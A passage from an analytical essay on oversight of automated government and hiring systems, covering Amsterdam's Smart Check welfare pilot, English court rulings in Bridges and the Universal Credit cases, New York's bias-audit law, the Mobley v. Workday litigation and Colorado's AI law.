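The pilot's design makes it hard to settle this disagreement. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. But Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, leaving no caseworker results from the same period for comparison. The Algorithm Register entry fits the Lighthouse account better, because it describes staff checking applications after the model flagged them. A stronger pilot would have had caseworkers screen the same applications without seeing the model's scores.

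### What happened to the people it flagged

The pilot could affect real applicants, unlike the earlier test. According to the register entry, an enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application needed investigating. If it did, a second officer investigated and gave advice, and someone in the income department made the final decision.

These steps gave staff a chance to correct a wrong flag before anyone lost their benefit, but an applicant could still face intrusive questions and a late payment. Neither the city's project overview nor the reporters' articles cover what happened to individual applicants or mention any compensation. Amsterdam had around 35,000 welfare recipients by the end of 2024, so it is fair to credit the pilot with limiting the harm, but not with preventing it.

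The city could probably have exposed fewer people to the model's mistakes. The reweighted model's earlier results came from its training data and from the same 2021–22 applications that had revealed the original bias, so the pilot appears to have been its first test on new applications. A second trial without consequences for applicants would have shown that the model flagged too many people, and might also have shown the reversed bias, though investigators would have spent time on checks that led to no action.

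### The council that wanted the project stopped

Amsterdam had a Participation Council of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest group representatives. City staff presented Smart Check to it in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop.

The council objected to treating age as a sign of risk, and to the lack of transparency and democratic control. It also considered processing every applicant's personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That figure is plausible, because if caseworkers flagged 7% of people and more than half of them had done nothing wrong, about 3% had a problem of some kind.

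The city removed age and some other inputs, then continued the project. The council had changed the model without being able to stop it, which supports Carney's doubts about co-design when users cannot decide whether to automate. A city guide, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence*, later described the council's contribution as "valuable input" and did not mention that the council had asked the city to stop.

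Elected politicians had little more influence at that stage. City council members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have supported Smart Check because its members feared another scandal. Officials' stronger argument was that stopping the model would leave a biased human process in place. The city executive made the general point in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter to the local audit office. It agreed with the auditors that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm, and argued that a well-designed algorithm can reduce bias.

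The city's own figures support this reply, which is a good argument against assuming that caseworkers are fairer. But it does not address the objection to the project's purpose. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and still opposed the model. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with living costs, paperwork and its distrust of recipients. A lower error rate would not have changed that view, so the city needed to settle the project's purpose before it paid for a model.

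The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024. Its former members cannot join the successor body (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). The same rule applies to former members of the new body, so it looks like an ordinary term limit, but it also excludes the people who had learned most about Smart Check.

### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify it. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024.

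De Koning and others had wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that might have brought the total close to the 7,000 applications in the example above, but it would have exposed several thousand more people to a model that might discriminate against them. Groot Wassink was right to stop a live trial on that evidence. Further testing without consequences for applicants would have been a reasonable alternative, at least for those who accepted the project's purpose.

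The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. This was less than it had expected to save in three months, so the experiment was a reasonable risk if the aim was sound. IJmker recalled a colleague asking whether the city could have spent the money on staff to help residents in person.

Stopping was also fairly easy because the city did not yet depend on the model, whereas the Australian government had been counting on the savings from Robodebt. The childcare scandal had also made continuing politically dangerous, and Groot Wassink later told the council that other parties would rightly have criticised a biased pilot. A city without that history might have accepted the favourable evaluation and carried on.

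Certainty is too strict a standard for future pilots because no model or caseworker could meet it. Before a pilot begins, a city should decide how large a gap between groups it will tolerate, how many applications it needs to detect one, and what result would end the trial. It should also let someone outside the project team decide whether the model has passed. Amsterdam's executive moved towards this in its letter to the auditors by promising that high-risk algorithms would need its approval.

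### Back to the caseworkers

No new model replaced Smart Check. Caseworkers went back to choosing which applications to investigate, although the city's own analysis had found their choices biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that returning to this process was also a decision. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare work but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

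Bodaar said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. However, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* entry, the city has used an algorithm since July 2025 to pick out requests for local tax relief that qualify, and a member of staff makes the final decision. De Zwart had suggested software that would look for people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied.

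## English courts: judges enforcing duties to assess in advance

Amsterdam's officials tested their fraud model and dropped it without anyone suing them. In England and Wales, people can take a public body to court for skipping checks that the law requires before launch. The Court of Appeal decided two important cases about government software in the summer of 2020. One concerned police facial recognition, a form of machine learning, and the other concerned the fixed-rule software that calculates Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes.

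### Facial recognition in Cardiff

South Wales Police began a trial of live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras on vans or poles filmed passers-by, and software compared their faces with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If a passer-by's face was similar enough to one on the watchlist, an officer looked at both pictures and decided whether to alert colleagues nearby. The system almost immediately deleted the facial data of people who didn't match. It may have scanned 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018.

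Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed South Wales Police's facial recognition cameras had filmed him on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest the following March. He applied for judicial review with support from the campaign group Liberty. The High Court rejected his claim, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds of appeal in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Tomlinson (2020), in *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, called the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

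The first ground concerned the right to private life. Police may interfere with that right only under accessible rules that limit their discretion. The force's documents allowed the watchlist to include suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The last category could cover anyone who interested the police. The force had set out only where it had used the cameras in the past, which ranged from music and sporting events to indoor arenas. The judges held that this gave individual officers too much discretion over who went on the watchlist and where the cameras were used. They declined to write the rules themselves, but accepted that a force could do so in its own published policies.

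Bridges also won on the data protection impact assessment, which the police must complete before they start this kind of processing. The judges thought some of his criticisms were unfair, because the police had considered privacy and explained that the cameras would scan large numbers of people. But the police had assumed that their use of the system would be lawful, so they had not assessed the risks of giving officers so much discretion. This ground added little to the first in Bridges's own case. It matters more for other systems, because it means that even a careful assessment can fail if it rests on a legal mistake. An assessment of Robodebt that assumed averaging was lawful would have had the same flaw.

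### The duty to look for bias

The third successful ground relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. A body must do this before it adopts a policy and for as long as the policy continues, and it cannot delegate the duty to a supplier. If it lacks the information it needs, it must take reasonable steps to get it.

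The police had completed an equality assessment in April 2017 and found nothing to investigate further. The High Court accepted this, partly because nobody had shown that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal disagreed with this reasoning because the duty exists to make public bodies find out whether their software is biased.

The police offered their own figures, from an officer who had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no sign of bias. Of the 188 alerts for men, 124 were false (66%), compared with 84 of the 102 for women (82%). But nobody could tell from these figures whether the system was biased without knowing how many men and women had walked past the cameras. If half the crowd were women, women were less likely than men to trigger a false alert, but if only a quarter were women, they were about twice as likely.

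The police could not supply the missing numbers because the system had deleted the data as one of its main privacy safeguards. They would have needed a separate test, perhaps with volunteers whose sex and ethnicity they knew. It makes sense to run such a test before launch.

The supplier said it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and on a wide range of ethnicities, but would not release the details because it considered them commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that the police could not rule out bias without those details. The judges did not decide whether the software was biased, but held that the police had broken the duty because they had neither checked for bias themselves nor asked anyone independent to do so. A public body therefore cannot use a supplier's secrecy as an excuse for failing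 to check software for bias.

The judges also found that it was not enough for an officer to check every match. They pointed out that people misidentify faces too, and that the officer's check did not show whether the software was biased. The Canadian judge in the Haghshenas visa case later gave much more weight to the role of a human officer.

All three grounds enforced duties that the police should have met before they switched on the cameras, but the ruling came 40 months after the trial began. The equality duty also governs only how a public body reaches its decision. If the police had investigated properly, they would have had considerable freedom to choose how much weight to give the results, although separate rules prohibit discrimination itself.

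Bridges lost on one ground that could cause difficulty in other cases about mass systems. He argued that the judges should consider the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned, but they held that a negligible effect does not become weightier because other people experience it too. That reasoning may be sensible for a momentary scan, but it would be a poor way to judge small underpayments to thousands of people. The judges left room for a wider view when someone challenges a general policy instead of two particular deployments.

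South Wales Police did not appeal. It and London's Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory test the software. In 2023 the laboratory reported no statistically significant difference between groups at strict match settings but more false matches for black people at looser ones, a pattern that a description of the training photographs would not have revealed.

### Two wages in one month

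The amount of Universal Credit a person gets depends on the wages they receive in each monthly assessment period, which starts on the day of the month they first claimed. Many employers pay early if payday falls on a weekend or bank holiday. For some claimants, this put two months' wages in one period and none in the next.

Danielle Johnson, a single mother, worked as a school dinner lady. She earned £472 a month, paid on the last working day of the month. Her assessment periods began on the last day of each month. In 2018 she could earn £192 in each period before her benefit fell, and then lost 63p of benefit for every further pound she earned. The table uses her maximum award of about £950.

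| Wages counted in the period | Reduction in benefit | Award |
|---|---|---|
| One (£472) | 63% of £280 = £176.40 | £773.60 |
| Two (£944) | 63% of £752 = £473.76 | £476.24 |
| None | £0 | £950.00 |

Her paydays on 31 May and 29 June fell in the same period, which left the next period with no wages. Her benefit fell by £473.76 over those two periods, compared with £352.80 over two ordinary months. She permanently lost the £120.96 difference because she could use only one of her two £192 allowances. Four periods in 2018 had no wages, so she lost about £484 that year.

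The swings also made budgeting hard. Johnson went overdrawn, and another claimant fell about £1,800 behind on her rent and used a food bank. A third was reluctant to accept a promotion because being paid the higher wage twice in one period would have reduced her benefit to zero.

### Why the judges called it irrational

The High Court had tried to solve the problem of early paydays by interpreting the regulations to allow adjustments. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) because it would have required officials to work out which period each payment related to, when Parliament had wanted a calculation that a computer could do. The judges then asked whether any reasonable minister would have refused to add an exception for early paydays. Johnson and three other claimants won on this test, which claimants rarely do.

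The government's main arguments were about cost and automation. It had already spent £1.3 billion on the computer system. One official estimated that changing the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million, while another spoke of hundreds of millions. Correcting a case by hand would take about an hour and a half, so a single correction for each of the possibly 85,000 people affected would take more than 127,000 hours.

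The judges accepted that automation mattered but did not believe the software was so hard to change. The early paydays were predictable from a calendar, and a program could recognise two similar wages and move one to the next period. Lady Justice Rose observed that the government had amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer", a phrase the legal scholar Jed Meers borrowed for the title of an article. The fault was also arbitrary and discouraged people from working, which Universal Credit was meant to encourage.

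The scale of the losses supports the ruling. If all 85,000 people lost as much as Johnson, they would lose a total of £41 million a year, more than five times the lowest estimate of the repair cost.

A simple test could have caught the error before launch. Officials could have entered a claimant paid at the end of the month and run the software through a year's calendar. In 2012 they had worked out that weekends and bank holidays would affect 30 million benefit payments a year, but their presentation did not consider the same effect on wages. The equality duty was less useful here, because the fault depended on when someone had claimed, and looking for effects on women or ethnic minorities might not have revealed it. Johnson had argued that the government breached the duty, but the High Court disagreed.

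The government amended the regulations in November 2020 to let officials move a wage into a different period. But people with earlier decisions could still have to challenge them to get a correction. In the Upper Tribunal's *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, a claimant challenged four decisions from 2020, two of which the government had made after it lost the Johnson case. According to the Upper Tribunal, these decisions had set the claimant's benefit at zero for periods that included two wages. A lower tribunal had held that the Johnson ruling could not help the claimant. The Upper Tribunal set aside all four decisions and told the government to make them again.

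### A larger loss and a failed appeal

Sharon Pantellerisco was paid the minimum wage of £8.21 an hour to care for her grandmother, who had dementia, for 16 hours a week. Universal Credit caps total benefits, but the government lifts the cap for people who earn at least as much in a month as someone working those hours at that wage, which came to £569.23. Her employer paid her every four weeks, so in 11 out of 12 monthly periods she received only £525.44.

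That shortfall of less than £44 cost her about £490 in each of the 11 periods, or nearly £5,400 a year, about 11 times Johnson's loss. The High Court found this irrational too, relying heavily on the reasoning in Johnson, but the government won the appeal.

In *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2021), the Court of Appeal distinguished the case from Johnson's by the source of each fault. Johnson's employer paid her monthly, which the system was designed for, and the problem arose only because banks close at weekends. Pantellerisco's problem came from the basic policy choices to assess people by calendar month and count money when they received it. Both Houses of Parliament had approved the regulations. To help her, the software would have had to count some wages before she received them.

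The obvious fix for someone in her position is for the software to multiply her payment by 13/12 when it checks the threshold, because thirteen four-weekly payments make a year's pay. The result is exactly £569.23. Employers already reported how often they paid people. But the government worried that this calculation could be wrong for people with several jobs or changing hours.

That is a reasonable concern, but the government did not explain it in any detail, and the judges still found it sufficient. Pantellerisco's lawyers had not proposed a specific fix. When the judges asked for one, her barrister suggested returning to a test based on hours worked, which would have undone a deliberate policy. A claimant who challenges a complicated system may therefore need to show how to fix it, even though the government knows far more about how it works.

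The two rulings suggest that judges are more willing to correct a narrow fault than to reopen a basic design choice, so the best time to question such a choice is before launch. A test on workers with different pay cycles could have exposed Pantellerisco's problem while the threshold was still easy to change.

### Can a lawsuit guide the next system?

Sales (2025), in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, uses Bridges and Johnson to argue that judicial review both corrects past mistakes and sets out principles that government lawyers can apply when officials plan another system.

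This argument fits Bridges well. Both sides wanted guidance before police forces across the country adopted the technology, and the judges said they hoped that every force planning to use it would check for bias. Johnson offers less guidance, since one judge stressed that the case depended on its own circumstances. Sales also concludes from Johnson that judges are unlikely to put efficiency ahead of claimants' rights. That seems too optimistic given Pantellerisco, which he does not discuss.

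Sales is more persuasive when he argues that no single mechanism is enough. Voluntary guidance is flexible, but public bodies under financial pressure can ignore it. Data protection law is binding but has produced few precedents, and it protects only information about people. The EU's AI Act is more comprehensive, though he worries it may hold back useful systems. He expects judicial review to fill some of the gaps. In Bridges, a lawsuit enforced the equality duty that Parliament had created, and a laboratory could then do the testing.

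Secrecy and complexity make such lawsuits difficult. Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, distinguishes between systems that suppliers keep secret, systems that only programmers can read, and systems too complex for anyone to understand fully. He suggests disclosing code to a restricted group and letting lawyers question experts, but admits that this would be slow and expensive. If a public body could not explain its system, judges might have to presume that the decision was unlawful and order an official to decide again. That would help the person who sued, but others would benefit only if the body also stopped using the system.

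A claimant may also struggle to prove that the system affected them. South Wales Police could not check whether the cameras had scanned Bridges and accepted his account for practical reasons, but another force could have disputed it.

Few people could bring these cases alone. Liberty supported Bridges, and the Child Poverty Action Group acted for three of the four claimants in Johnson and for Pantellerisco. Johnson's case, over a loss of about £484 a year, took more than two years to reach its final ruling.

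The three-month deadline is less of a problem while a system is still running. Bridges filed his claim more than six months after the second deployment, but he was also challenging the continuing use of the cameras, and the police agreed that the case could go ahead. Someone who learns years later why software refused a single application is in a much weaker position.

### The new rules on automated decisions

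The UK relaxed its main data protection rule on automated decisions in 2026. Article 22 of the UK GDPR had given people a right not to be subject to a significant decision made entirely by software, unless a contract required the decision, legislation authorised it with safeguards, or the person gave explicit consent.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced this with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Sales explains that the general restriction now applies only to decisions that use especially sensitive information, such as medical records. For other decisions, organisations have more freedom to use software alone, but they must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and arrange for a human to intervene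 if they ask.

The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes it as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards, and notes that it does not apply to earlier decisions. The ICO consulted on new guidance from 31 March to 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The guidance will matter most where an official approves the software's results with little thought, because the safeguards depend on whether the official's involvement is meaningful.

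Britain has therefore moved partly in the opposite direction from countries that are adding checks before launch, by removing some limits on when organisations can automate decisions and relying more on people to object afterwards. The change may affect benefits agencies less, because legislation could already authorise their automated decisions.

The right to human intervention can help when software uses a wrong fact, such as a job that has ended. It would have done little for Johnson before the regulations changed, because they required any official reviewing her award to count both wages.

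## Hiring software in the United States: bias audits and lawsuits

In the Bridges case, English judges held that the police should have found out whether their facial recognition software was biased. New York City similarly requires private employers to get an independent bias audit before they use certain software to help choose whom to hire or promote. Most of this software uses machine learning. People who think hiring software has discriminated against them can also sue. The best-known American lawsuit, against the software company Workday, has gone on for almost four years without a court deciding whether the software is biased.

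### What a New York audit measures

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer or employment agency may use a covered tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public and candidates have received notice.

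The city's rules define a covered tool narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), they cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion. An employer that bases 40% of its decision on a score and 60% on an interview therefore needs no audit, even though the score could decide many close cases. The law also doesn't cover simple filters if people set all the criteria. A filter that rejects anyone with a six-month gap in employment needs no audit, though it could exclude many women who took time off to raise children.

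The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), a collection of the law, the rules and the city's answers to common questions, explains how the audit works. The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is the percentage of a group that the tool selects divided by the percentage for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 60% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67.

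Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal a bias that doesn't show in the separate figures. Suppose four groups of applicants are the same size, and a tool selects 60% each of white men and Black women but 40% each of white women and Black men. It selects half of the applicants of each sex and half of each race, so the separate ratios are all 1, but the ratio for white women and for Black men is 0.67.

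If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss bias among the top scorers. For example, 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women might score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. If recruiters interview only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer in New York can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a hiring practice needs a closer look, and publication might still prompt a lawsuit under other discrimination laws. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, and it doesn't test whether the tool chooses good employees.

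Employers must also tell candidates how to request a different selection process. The city's rules do not require employers to offer one, so DLA Piper overstates the provision when it calls it a right to opt out.

### Employers that publish nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (fewer than 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

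The other 373 employers may not use a covered tool, may have decided that the law does not cover how they use it, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, because an employer that publishes nothing does not have to explain why. The study calls this "null compliance". The missing audits therefore do not show how many of the 373 are breaking the law.

Employers' discretion may also make the published results look better than those for hiring software in general. Nearly all the audits in the study reported ratios above 0.8. An employer that got a ratio of 0.5 might have dropped the tool, which would be a success for the law. Or it might have given the score slightly less weight, decided it no longer needed an audit, and published nothing.

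In a larger search, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found only 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies.

The city could reduce this uncertainty cheaply by requiring large employers to list the hiring software they use and explain why any unaudited tool falls outside the law. Inspectors could then check these statements, though some would be self-serving.

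### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller concluded that DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The auditors tested the process by calling the city's helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Better call handling would help only to a limited extent, because applicants cannot easily tell when an employer has used a covered tool without an audit.

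The auditors also rechecked DCWP's review of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations, involving issues such as the bias auditor's independence, the data and how the company had published the results. All 32 companies had published bias audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that published none.

An employer can be fined up to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation could lead to $547,500 in penalties over a year. If the chance of getting caught is 1% (an invented figure), the expected penalty is only $5,475, which may well be less than the price of an audit. A large penalty has little effect if hardly anyone pays it, as in Shavell's model of lawsuits.

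DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, including better complaint handling and more technical help. But it declined to research why so few people complained, to fully investigate the possible violations the auditors had found, or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, so the main weakness, its reliance on complaints, remains.

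The agency may still change its approach. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more aggressive enforcement across DCWP's work under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. Proactive checks of hiring software would be a sensible use of the added resources.

### Suing the company that made the software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected each time, sometimes within hours. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) describes the argument that the software learns from employers' existing staff and so repeats past biases. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have indicated his race.

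Workday disputes that account of how it trains the software and says its customers control their own hiring. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with the job's requirements and are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. The tools could still be biased, as Amsterdam's first welfare fraud model was biased by nationality without using it as an input.

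In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate. She let the claim of disparate impact proceed, which means that an apparently neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. The impact ratio measures this kind of harm, but a disparity alone does not decide a case, because the defendant can try to justify the practice.

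The larger question was whether applicants could sue a vendor that had never employed them. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates for employers. But it could be the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. At this stage, Lin decided only that Mobley's allegations were plausible. The agent theory matters because a vendor's error can affect applicants at thousands of employers, whereas Local Law 144 imposes duties on each employer separately.

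The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, had supported Mobley earlier in the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that President Trump ordered the agency in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Private lawsuits are more important now that the federal government has withdrawn from this kind of enforcement.

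### Who is in the case

On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the standard at this first stage is low. This stage mainly serves to let people know about the case, and the court examines the evidence more strictly after both sides have gathered it.

Workday objected that the group could include "hundreds of millions" of people. Lin replied in the certification order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

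More than 15,000 people have joined. Even if only 100 million were eligible, that would be about one in 6,700, an even smaller share than Carney estimated for Robodebt challenges. A class action would cover far more people because it includes everyone who fits the class definition unless they opt out. The applicants asked for one in September 2026, covering race, sex, age and disability.

On 10 November Workday opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, that each customer chooses which features to turn on and how to set them up, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley first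 sued.

The age claim could fail on appeal even if the applicants prove that the software disadvantages older people. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Lin ruled that applicants can, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

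### What discovery has produced

In an American lawsuit, each side can use discovery to compel the other to provide evidence before trial, including documents, data and sworn testimony. Either side can also demand evidence from outsiders, such as Workday's customers.

Discovery has shown who uses the software, which New York's published audits do not. Lin ordered Workday to identify customers that used its AI hiring features, People Matters reported, and the applicants' lawyers received a customer list in October 2025. According to Workday's latest filing, 112 of the employers that applicants named in their statements had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not. A Workday witness testified that more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers went through the company's recruiting software in 2024.

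Workday argues that applicants describe the same rejection or silence from employers with the feature and employers without it. This is a fair reason to doubt that the software caused any particular rejection, but it is weak evidence about bias. A better test would compare success rates. For example, if employers without the feature advanced 10% of younger applicants and 8% of older ones, while similar employers with it advanced 10% and 5%, the impact ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.50. That would suggest the software contributed to the gap. The data obtained so far cannot be used to run this test for age because, according to Workday, it does not include age. The applicants' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

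The applicants' lawyers are partly responsible for the slow progress. In an *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had had the list of Workday's customers for three months but had sent those customers no demands, and they seemed not to have downloaded some documents until months after receiving them.

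But a ruling in May 2026 showed that even diligent lawyers would have had trouble. The applicants wanted Workday's bias tests and its customers' records on applicants. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests. She could not make Workday hand over its customers' records because it had no legal right to obtain them on demand. Some customers had meanwhile told the applicants to ask Workday. She did order Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring.

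Beeler held that the bias tests were confidential legal advice because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were meant to advise the company, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. That confidentiality may not cover the underlying data, since PYMNTS reported that Workday had to produce the historical data behind its audits. The applicants could use it to run some of their own tests.

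An employer could not keep the results of a New York audit secret in this way, because the law requires it to publish a summary. Compulsory audits can therefore give people evidence that they might not get through a lawsuit. However, the ruling encourages companies to run their most revealing tests through lawyers, as Maatman and colleagues advise, and to publish only what the law demands. A stronger audit law would require a wider range of tests, including tests for age bias.

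### Evidence and outcomes in 168 cases

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) studied whether people who challenge algorithmic decisions do better when they can get evidence about the system. Stewart searched legal databases, reviewed about 800 results, and added regulators' enforcement actions and cases from academic surveys, journalism and campaign groups. The final 168 cases date from 2012 to 2025 and come from 19 countries. In each case, somebody formally challenged a harmful decision in which an algorithm had played a material part.

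Stewart then classified how much evidence the challengers had obtained. "Full" access meant inputs, outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases, while "partial" access meant outputs or overall patterns. Stewart counted a challenge as successful if it led to a court victory, an order to change something, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still running | Success rate in finished cases |
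|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with full access to the algorithm have a lower success rate than those with partial access because of six cases against online platforms. In those cases, the challengers had examined the algorithms in detail but still lost because American law protects platforms from many claims over what their users post.

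Detailed explanations of how the system had reached its decision made little difference. Four people received them but could not get evidence to check them, and all four lost.

As Stewart acknowledges, these figures do not show that access to evidence causes success. Lawyers prefer cases they expect to win, and judges may grant more discovery when a claim looks strong, so a strong case could lead to both access and victory. Money could also lead to both. Government agencies and well-funded organisations got evidence in all 85 of their finished cases, so there are no similar cases without evidence to compare them with.

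The method also raises doubts. Stewart classified every case alone, and reclassifying 50 of them two weeks later tested only consistency. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific claims about how the system behaved, which is also a sign of a strong case. The paper also gives different counts of the cases that failed despite access, but the differences are too small to change the pattern.

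The unfinished cases could change it more. If all 17 without access eventually succeeded and all 31 with access failed, the success rates would be 64% without access and 72% with it. That outcome is very unlikely, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the 11 finished cases without access.

Stewart proposes letting rejected applicants test the system themselves, without filing a lawsuit. In one hypothetical example, a 58-year-old applicant scores 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises to 0.71. The employer would have to justify the difference. Each applicant could run up to 50 tests, enough to look for bias but too few, Stewart argues, to determine how the system works.

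This would suit an applicant like Mobley, who could have removed Morehouse College from his résumé and seen whether his score changed. Such a test is also more useful to an individual applicant than a group average. But a company could program the software to behave better during tests, so regulators would need to run surprise checks. The company would also have to build the testing service and keep old versions of the model, so the proposal is as much a design-time control as a form of review.

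### Colorado's attempt to combine both approaches

Colorado's 2024 AI law combined early checks with later review. An employer that used a high-risk system would have had to assess it for discrimination every year, much as Canadian departments assess their own systems. If the system contributed to a rejection, the applicant could have learned the reasons, corrected wrong data and appealed to a human where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could have enforced the law. A company that complied would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could have rebutted that presumption.

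Legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and in May 2026 they reportedly replaced the law with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189, due to take effect in January 2027. The replacement appears to drop the compulsory impact assessments but keep explanations, corrections and human review.

If so, Colorado has kept the half that works best for individual mistakes. Applicants could correct a résumé that the software had misread, but they might find nothing to correct if a biased model had marked them down.

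Illinois and Connecticut also do not require audits, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and has required them to tell employees when they use it, but the state has postponed the detailed rules on those notices. Connecticut will require notices from October 2027 and let courts consider a company's bias tests when they decide discrimination claims. Letting courts consider the tests gives companies a reason to run them, but also a reason to show the court only the favorable results.

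## When approval replaces liability: American medical devices and the EU AI Act

American law gives some makers of medical devices much stronger protection than the rebuttable presumption in Colorado's 2024 AI law. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has fully approved a device, federal law pre-empts most of injured patients' state-law claims, however good their evidence. The EU's AI Act also requires checks before launch, but passing them does not protect a company from lawsuits.

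### Two routes to market

Until 1976 the FDA approved new drugs but not new medical devices. Congress gave the agency power over devices that year, after more than 500 lawsuits over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to serious infections and several deaths.

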